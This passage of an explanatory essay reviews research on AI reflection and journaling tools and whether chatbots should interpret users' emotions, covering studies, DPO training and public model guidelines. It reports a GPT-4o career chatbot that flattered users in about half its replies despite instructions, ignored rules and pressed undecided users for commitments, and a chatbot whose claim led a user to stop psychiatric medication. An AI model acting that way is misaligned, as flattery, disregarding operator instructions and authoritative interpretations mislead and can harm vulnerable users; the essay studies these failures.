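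In the first six-day period, actors who received questions rated journaling 1.3 points less burdensome on a seven-point scale than those who wrote freely. They also felt 1 point more confident about playing the role and 0.6 points more motivated. With questions, actors began writing after 142 seconds on average, compared with 228 without. Their understanding of the character did not differ detectably, and their entries were about as long. The group wrote 26.5 entries a day both with questions (159 over six days) and without (212 over eight days). The questions seem to have made it easier to start writing without improving the actors' understanding, although both groups already rated their understanding highly by the end.

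The questions also affected what the actors wrote about. Entries written with them contained about 1.1 more negative emotion words per hundred words, and 0.6 more positive ones. One actor complained that the AI "kept asking depressing questions" when they wanted to write about something positive. Such questions may suit someone rehearsing a tragedy, but the woman writes just before bed. A tool that asks her every evening what upset her could make her days seem worse than they were, without offering an interpretation she could reject. A choice of three questions helps, as long as they aren't all about her troubles.

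Deliberately ambiguous designs go further by giving the user something to interpret without suggesting a direction. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which ambiguous displays of personal data encouraged people to draw their own inferences. They add that little is known about how this ambiguity affects vulnerable users.

*I'm Very Happy for It to Start Hallucinating a Little Bit* (Sim, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work with generative AI. The researchers asked 50 adults to make a clay object about something that mattered to them while chatting with a system called ClayFlect. A webcam photographed the clay every three minutes, and the AI could place it in a generated scene. The designers instructed the model to use tentative phrases such as "this may evoke" and never to state what an object revealed about its maker.

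Participants treated the AI's pictures as suggestions. One man had made a mug to represent his gratitude for ordinary routines, and the AI added a hand holding it, which he hadn't planned but liked because it showed how the mug appeared in his daily life. A woman trying to express hopelessness received a picture of someone carrying rocks and decided that it captured only one possible side of her experience. Another participant used the AI's ideas about colour but largely ignored what it suggested about her emotions. Afterwards, 46 of the 50 participants agreed that they had stayed in control, and 36 agreed that the AI had inspired further reflection. Everyone used the same system, so these ratings can't show whether using clay alone would have worked as well.

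The pictures were usefully ambiguous because each showed something specific, such as a hand on a mug, and left its meaning open. Vague language is much less useful, because people readily recognise themselves in sentences that fit everyone, as Forer's students did. Drosos and colleagues mention a tool that lacked context and gave users reflections that "felt akin to horoscope readings". An uncaptioned chart of the woman's sleep and clinic visits would give her something specific to interpret, whereas "You may be carrying more than you realise" could apply to almost anyone. Even the chart wouldn't be neutral, because someone would have chosen to include clinic visits and leave out, say, how often her sister rings during dinner.

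Participants also had the clay, which the AI couldn't alter. They could ignore the AI's latest picture and keep shaping without having to correct the software first. A journal app could similarly include a page that the AI can't write on, or one that it can't read.

### Evidence and correction

Users can check an interpretation if the app shows which entries it is based on. Thirteen of the 20 people in Kim and colleagues' survey said that transparency, such as clear references for AI-generated insights, would increase their trust. Only six chose an explanation of the AI's reasoning. References may well be more useful, because a user can reread what she wrote and judge whether it supports the app's claim, but she can't easily judge an account of how a model works.

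There is little evidence that showing people more information alongside an AI's interpretation makes them more discerning. *Supporting The Many Lives of Personal Data with Rebite* (2026) mentions a system that pairs written summaries with timelines to help experts question the AI's inferences about other people's data, but a tired user reviewing their own data may not question them as an expert would. In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) warn that extra information can make a model's output seem more valid, so that people check it less. They cite a review that found fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI tested with human participants whether people could interpret the output.

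References are most misleading when they are selective. Six entries in which the woman sounds weary of the clinic are weaker support for an interpretation if she also wrote eight in which she and her mother laughed all the way home. An app should therefore search for entries that count against its interpretation as well as entries that support it. It should also mention obvious gaps, such as having no record of how she slept. Even then, the entries are evidence only about what caused the outburst, and she still has to decide for herself whether the arrangement is fair.

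Users need a way to correct the app when it is wrong. Eleven of the 20 survey respondents said that if AI misinterpreted an entry, they would want to correct it easily. Six wanted the AI to apologise and let them decide whether to update the interpretation. Nobody wanted an automatic update or follow-up questions. The dislike of follow-up questions makes sense, because answering them would give the user more work after the AI's mistake.

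ClayFlect shows how tiresome corrections can become. One participant asked it to "tilt the house back" and then to rotate the house by 90 degrees, but the pictures kept coming back wrong and she gave up. "Physical one can control, digital one cannot control," she said. Another noticed an inaccurate background and left it alone because it didn't matter to her. Sim and colleagues conclude that being able to edit an AI's output is not enough if the user has to do all the work of making it match what she means.

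A reflection tool therefore shouldn't treat silence as agreement. If the woman ignores the remark about resentment and goes to bed, the app has no evidence of whether it was right. Corrections also have to apply to whatever the software has stored. If she deletes the sentence from her entry, a summary based on it might remain in the system's memory, so replying "That's not it" should remove both. After a few weeks, the app could delete interpretations she never confirmed and keep her own words.

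### Friction, fading support and usage reports

Designers sometimes add friction, a deliberate obstacle that slows people down so they think before accepting AI output. Drosos and colleagues tested a mild form in an experiment on office work. They asked 24 people to shortlist charities for funding or films for a family evening, with AI suggesting the criteria. For half of them, each suggestion came with a short critique of its limitations, risks or biases.

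In interviews and while thinking aloud, people said the critiques made them refine their goals or notice what they had missed. But the researchers found no significant difference in overall scores for reflection or trust, or in how varied the shortlists were. People who saw critiques scored worse on one item, agreeing less that they had "considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong", with an average of 3.1 out of 5 compared with 4.1 for the others.

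Participants may have relied on the software to raise doubts. If an app regularly warns the woman that its interpretations could be wrong, she might similarly assume that an interpretation without a warning is sound. Chance is also a good explanation, because the questionnaire had 14 items. If the critiques had no effect and the items were independent, the probability of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. With only 12 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a real benefit.

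Reading a warning takes almost no effort, so it may be the wrong kind of friction. Unfinished sentences, as in Augmentiary, and instructions to write her own explanation first both require the user to produce something. These seem more promising because she can't satisfy them by scrolling past, though no trial has compared them with warnings for personal reflection. But she may close the app, or type "tired" just to get to the answer. If she then asks a general chatbot, where she can get an answer without having to write anything first, the friction has only moved her to a tool with fewer protections.

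Fading support means giving less help as a person gets better at managing without it. The AI's questions stopped abruptly after six days, and several actors felt lost, which suggests that help should be withdrawn gradually. One remembered thinking, "What should I do?" about something they used to do alone. Another, preparing for a new audition, wondered what the AI would have asked, so the habit of questioning may have stayed, and fading might work. Kang and colleagues did not test gradual withdrawal.

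An app could move the woman from specific questions to general ones, and then ask her to write her own. It would have to let her go back to an earlier step in a bad month, since people don't get steadily better at coping with family illness. A company that earns money from daily use has little reason to help people stop needing its app, so tools that gradually reduce support may be more likely to come from researchers or health services.

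A usage report is meant to correct a habit by making it visible. The reports that Cheng and colleagues gave their donors surprised many of them, but nobody knows whether such reports change what people do. They can also make people feel bad without helping them. Drosos and colleagues cite research in which people reflected negatively on themselves after seeing that their records didn't match what they thought they did, for example when someone who wanted to read serious news had mostly read lighter stories.

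Raw counts are especially easy to misread. Fourteen requests for an explanation might mean that the woman had a hard month or that she enjoys arguing with the app. Her habits would be clearer from how often she wrote her own explanation first and how many suggestions she rejected or changed. But if the app displayed the second figure, she might reject good suggestions to look independent.

### When someone is stuck, ruminating or distressed

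Most of these designs assume that the user could interpret her experience if the software gave her room, but sometimes she can't. A person who is ruminating already has plenty of room, and she uses it to repeat the same thought. Asking "What else were you feeling?" may prompt her to repeat it again. A specific alternative such as "Maybe she was worried about Mum and it came out as criticism" could interrupt the rumination.

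The studies offer some support for more active help. Augmentiary's users valued suggestions most clearly when they were stuck, and its designers want the software to take more initiative when reflection stalls. A ClayFlect participant pointed out that very open-ended support is hard for people who don't know where to begin. In Kim and colleagues' survey, people wanted more structured support for sadness and anxiety than for joy or inspiration. A tool that only asked questions would fail some users when they most needed help, and preserving their autonomy would not be a good reason to withhold it.

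But distress also makes an interpretation harder to resist. Pendse and colleagues review research suggesting that distressed people are more likely to interpret neutral information negatively and to jump to conclusions from limited information. They also find it harder to reflect on new information, and may more easily accept it as fact and act on it, particularly if it seems to come from an authority. Pendse and colleagues cite the case of a user who learned from a chatbot that she "wasn't actually schizophrenic" and stopped taking her medication.

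Pendse and colleagues propose an approach they call reflective interpretability. It requires that users can make sense of how a model produced its replies, know the limits of its support, and are encouraged to interpret the replies in ways that serve their long-term well-being. They borrow four methods from mental health care. Therapists often begin by explaining their role and its limits, and a chatbot could do the same when a conversation turns personal, then ask what kind of support the user wants. People who have repeated crises can write an advance directive, which sets out how they want others to treat them in the next one. Psychiatrists adjust a drug's dose based on the patient's reports, and a chatbot could likewise keep asking which approach helps and show how a different one would have answered. Patients can appeal when an insurer refuses to pay for care, and users should similarly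 be able to report a harmful reply and find out why it happened.

Nobody has yet tested this proposal as a whole. Its own evidence also raises a problem, because people who find it hard to reflect on new information may not benefit from extra explanations and choices. Pendse and colleagues recognise this problem. Many people turn to chatbots because they are easy to use, and added steps could put them off. Showing a user the model's intermediate reasoning could also backfire. If she read that the model's next step was to persuade her to shift her beliefs, she might well feel manipulated.

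The advance directive avoids much of this difficulty because the user does the thinking beforehand. While calm, the woman could instruct her app that if she writes about the same quarrel three nights in a row, it should stop asking questions, offer one or two other explanations and suggest that she call a particular friend. The app would then be following her own considered wishes, and it would only have to detect a repeated topic, which is much easier than judging her state of mind. She should be able to cancel the instruction, but perhaps not while she is writing the third entry late at night.

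What the app interprets matters as well as how actively it does so. An explanation of what caused the outburst may help her without settling what she thinks of her family. If she has mentioned sleeping badly all week, the app could reply, "You've had very little sleep since Monday, and that alone might explain why you snapped." She can check this against her own entries, and it gives her a good reason to put the phone down and sleep before deciding whether to keep driving her mother to the clinic.

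## Training and instructing models to leave interpretation to the user

These interfaces don't help someone who types the same entry into a general chatbot. Whether the chatbot interprets her entry depends on how the developer trained the model and on the instructions sent with her message, and researchers have tried changing both.

### The same question, answered in two ways

Suppose the woman asks a chatbot, "Why did I snap at my sister?" An oracular reply would interpret the quarrel for her, while a non-oracular one would leave that to her:

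- Oracular: "That sounds like a hard evening. You resent caring for your mother, and your sister got the anger."
- Non-oracular: "That sounds like a hard evening. People lose their temper more easily when they're tired, or when they're worried about something else. What was your sister saying just before?"

Both replies begin with the same sympathy because Cheng and colleagues treat warmth, helpfulness and detail as separate from whether a reply is oracular. In their example, facts about PhD programmes are non-oracular, while advice to do a PhD is oracular with or without supporting facts. They accept that replies can be more or less oracular, but use a yes-or-no label for simplicity. Even the second reply above isn't perfectly neutral, since it mentions tiredness first.

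### Telling the model what the user wants

The simpler of Cheng and colleagues' two interventions adds a description of the user's goal to each message.

| Goal | Part of the added text | Effect on oracular replies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-discovery | "The user wants to figure the matter out themselves" | Fewer |
| Learning | "The user wants to build durable understanding and skill" | Slightly fewer |
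| Fast answer | "The user wants the answer as quickly and directly as possible" | More |

They tested this on three closed models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which people can use only through the developer's service, and on four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The main test used only messages that had originally received an oracular reply, which left more room for improvement than usual. A random sample of 600 messages showed the same pattern.

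In another version, the model first had to choose which of the three goals the user had. The closed models chose "fast answer" for 49% to 58% of messages, while the open-weight models chose it for 0% to 8%. This may help explain why the large closed models tend to give more oracular replies.

Nobody asked the users what they had wanted, so the closed models weren't necessarily wrong. Someone who types "Write a text telling her I can't make it" probably wants a fast answer. But "Why did I snap at my sister?" doesn't show whether the user wants one, and a model that assumes she does may give her an explanation before she has said whether she wants it.

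When Cheng and colleagues told models to infer the user's three most plausible long-term goals before answering, the replies were about as oracular as before, so considering her long-term interests was apparently not enough. An explicit statement that she wanted to figure the matter out herself did make the replies less oracular.

### Training on pairs of replies

An instruction has to accompany every message, whereas training can change what a model does by default. For the second intervention, Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from pairs of replies to the same message, with one reply in each pair labelled as better. Older methods use such pairs to train a separate program that scores replies, then train the chatbot to earn high scores. DPO skips the scoring program. It adjusts the chatbot directly,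 making the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely than they were in a frozen copy of the original model:

score = β × [ln(*p*better / *q*better) − ln(*p*worse / *q*worse)]

loss = ln(1 + e^(−score))

*p* is the probability the chatbot in training gives a reply, *q* is the frozen copy's probability for the same reply, and β is a constant that controls how far the chatbot moves from the copy. Training lowers the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so the score is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the question to the woman four times as likely and the sentence about resentment half as likely. The score is then 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21, and the loss falls to 0.59.

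The training set contained 6,821 messages that had received oracular replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a less oracular alternative to each reply, and the alternative always counted as the better one. Cheng and colleagues trained only the four open-weight models, because DPO requires access to a model's weights. The training reduced oracular replies about as much as the instructions had, though its effect varied by model.

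Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the main judge of whether replies were oracular. The trained models may therefore have learned to write replies that Gemini rates as non-oracular, which isn't quite the same as learning to leave the judgement to the user. Two human annotators agreed fairly well with Gemini's ratings (kappas of 0.64 and 0.66), so the problem is probably not severe.

### What less oracular replies cost

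The models that became least oracular also got the lowest scores from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates the quality of replies. The DPO models asked more clarifying questions, and Cheng and colleagues think this lowered their scores because a question is less immediately helpful than an answer. If so, training on such scores will tend to remove the questions. Training on user ratings would tend to have the same effect, since users give above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. However, some of the new replies may have been worse for other reasons, since retraining a small model on a few thousand examples can damage it in other ways.

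The reward model favored oracular replies more strongly than people did. In two separate groups, 198 crowdworkers each judged ten pairs of replies, comparing an oracular reply with one from a DPO model. Those asked only which reply they preferred chose the less oracular one 46% of the time, compared with 53% for those asked to imagine that they wanted to "develop your own interpretation".

Both figures are close to an even split. The replies that left more interpretation to the user lost little immediate appeal, but they also had only a small advantage for their intended purpose. The 53% is barely distinguishable from chance (*p* = 0.048), and the standard test behind that p-value treats ten choices by one person as if ten people had made them, which overstates the certainty. The crowdworkers were also judging replies to strangers' messages, and someone upset about her own sister might find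 a question much more irritating or much more welcome than they did.

### An audit of a reflection chatbot's instructions

Most companies that build a journaling app on someone else's model can't easily retrain it, so they rely on a system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. To check how well this works, Nepal and colleagues examined all 17,930 messages from the two studies of career reflection in which chatbot users ended up slightly less committed than people who filled in a form. Two people coded a sample, and language models that had matched their coding labelled the rest. Both studies used GPT-4o, but the researchers rewrote the system prompt between them.

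| Instruction | Study | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | Complied in 72% of replies |
| Follow the scripted ending | Both | Complied in 97% to 98% of sessions |
| Ask one question at a time | First | Asked for two or more answers in 39% of replies |
| Collect at least 15 responses per session | First | Did so in 7% of sessions |
| Don't automatically validate everything the user says | Second | Praised or reassured in 52% of replies |
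| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | Raised a doubt or counterpoint in 1.2% of replies |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the chatbot followed only rules that someone could check from the transcript, and none about its manner. The evidence is especially clear for the instruction to challenge users. The first study's prompt had no such instruction, and the rate of challenges was 1.1%. Adding the instruction in the second study made no visible difference, and more than half of that study's users were never challenged in any of their four sessions. The two human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge (kappa of 0.34), but challenges would probably be rare under any reasonable definition.

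The conclusion is a little too strong for praise, which fell from 84% of replies to 52% after the researchers made the wording firmer. The participants were also different, so the new wording may not explain the drop. About 40% of the praise in the coders' sample consisted of brief openers such as "Great". The rest seems to have depended little on what people wrote, since the chatbot praised users about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing a setback, revising a plan or typing a few words.

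In their audit, Nepal and colleagues found only two messages in which the chatbot gave long, unprompted advice, and they conclude that the reflective work stayed with the participants. But in the second study, the chatbot restated or synthesised what people had said in 84% of its replies. One example in this category is "steady effort and support from your family are what keep you going", which explains what motivates the user, even if it sounds like a summary. The audit counted repetition and interpretation together, so it can't show how often the chatbot interpreted.

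It also shows how questions can pressure people. The prompt required the chatbot to get a decision at each stage, such as choosing one goal or one obstacle. About 15% of the time, users answered without deciding, and the chatbot almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then produced a commitment, but users worded these commitments less firmly than others (3.82 versus about 4.3 on a five-point scale).

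People who received more of these requests had more doubts about their careers at the end, after allowing for their earlier doubts (β = 0.25). This was the only one of 32 such associations to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The link may not be causal, because undecided people give the chatbot more reasons to ask again. The amount of praise had no detectable link with any outcome.

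An app can therefore press an interpretation on the woman without stating it. If it asks "Could this be about your mother?" and she says she doesn't know, asking again implies that the right answer is yes.

### Writing instructions that someone can check

Nepal and colleagues recommend rewriting vague rules so that anyone with the transcript can check whether the chatbot followed them. For example, "Do not be overly agreeable" could become a limit of one affirming clause per reply, with none in a reply that asks for a decision. To challenge the user, they suggest using a second model only to produce one counterpoint per session, and logging whether the user received it. They also suggest that the chatbot accept "I'm not sure" as an answer.

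A journaling app could treat interpretation in the same way. The chatbot in the trial ignored this kind of instruction: "Let the user find her own meaning." A checkable version would be "Do not name a motive the user has not mentioned, unless her last message asked for an explanation." A second program could check each reply against this rule before the woman sees it, and block the sentence about resentment.

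The check matters as much as the wording, because GPT-4o also broke simple countable rules, including the rule to ask a single question. Its compliance also declined during conversations. Early in a session, 82% of replies kept to the length limit, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn.

This decline may help explain why Cheng and colleagues had more success with a plain instruction. They attached theirs to each message, whereas the career chatbot had to follow a long list of rules throughout a conversation. They also tested newer models. An app could add a short statement of what the user wants to every entry, but nobody has tested whether the effect would last for months. To find out, a company would have to audit its transcripts and repeat the audit whenever it changed models.

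### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 because, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. One of the Model Spec's five values is to facilitate human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI had already said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, that it wanted models to "empower users to make their own best decisions".

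*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version that describes two ways a model can fail a user. A model that takes instructions too literally or aims for immediate approval is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this and help her reflect, but it should not treat the decision it predicts she would eventually make as one she has already made.

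The same reasoning applies to interpretations. A model might correctly predict that the woman would come to see her outburst as resentment if she thought about it for a week. Under OpenAI's principle, it could help her think about the outburst but shouldn't write as though she had already concluded this.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, since few people would mind a short warning. A harder case is someone who records a bad evening and asks for nothing.

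Anthropic takes a somewhat different approach in its constitution for Claude, judging reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. It wants Claude to help people reason well for themselves, without encouraging reliance for its own sake or giving deliberately vague answers. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the emphasis on principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. On personal questions, though, both companies broadly want a model that is frank and leaves the decision to the user.

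These documents state aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Developers can override most of the guidelines, according to OpenAI's account of the earlier version. If that is still true of the guidance on agency, a journaling company could instruct the model to interpret every entry. The career chatbot's failures don't show that these aims will fail too, because model developers can train a model towards them instead of relying on a prompt.

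### Testing whether models support human agency

HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models ask clarifying questions, avoid value manipulation, correct misinformation, defer important decisions to the user, encourage learning, and maintain social boundaries. The models tested gave low to moderate support for human agency overall. Anthropic's did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation, and more capable models were not consistently better. Developers have since replaced those models, so the ranking is out of date, but the uneven results are still a good reason not to rely on a single overall score. None of the six categories directly covers interpretations the user didn't request.

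Cheng and colleagues' measure of oracular replies comes closer. When they gave the same messages to several models, GPT-5.5's replies were the most oracular, even when the messages asked only for options or considerations, where a verdict is hardest to justify. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the October update, so the result doesn't show whether the new guidance works.

A low score on this measure isn't always a good sign. A small model may give fewer interpretations because it has less to offer, and a model that answered every question with "What do you think?" would get the lowest possible score. A better test would also check whether a reply was useful and whether the model gave its opinion when the user clearly asked for it.

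### When withholding a view is evasive or paternalistic

A model with a perfect score of that kind would justifiably annoy many users. Suppose the woman discovers that her sister has been secretly taking money from their mother's account, and asks a chatbot whether this is wrong. A balanced list of perspectives would be a bad answer because it could make her doubt something she sees clearly, and a friend who replied that way would seem cowardly. People can also find a tool that mostly asks questions unhelpful. One participant in the career trial complained that the study "didn't really teach me new methods or provide any resources".

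Replies that avoid interpreting the user can be less neutral than they look. If a user asks for common reasons why people snap at family, and the chatbot lists "resentment about caring for a parent" first, it has suggested that motive without having to defend it. The user could argue more easily with an openly stated opinion.

Withholding an interpretation can also override the user's wishes. A developer who secretly instructs the model that every user wants self-discovery, including those who ask for a direct answer, has decided for them what they want. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for having models follow people's instructions. If the company trained models to obey only the instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An app maker that believes people ought to do their own reflecting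 should be similarly cautious about imposing this on them.

However, these arguments concern people who have asked for a view, and they give a chatbot little reason to volunteer one. If the chatbot asks a question when the woman wanted an answer, she loses a few seconds and can say so, but if it explains her motives when she wanted to think, she can't unread the explanation. So it makes sense to start with a question when her wishes are unclear, and to answer if she then asks for an opinion.

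A chatbot can give an honest opinion while being modest about it. If the woman insists on knowing why she snapped, the chatbot, which has only two sentences to go on, could reply, "My best guess is that you were tired, because that's the only reason you've mentioned. I don't know enough to say more." That answers her question and makes clear how little information the answer is based on. Replying "There are many possible reasons, and only you can know" would be evasive, because the chatbot does have a best guess and she has asked to hear it.
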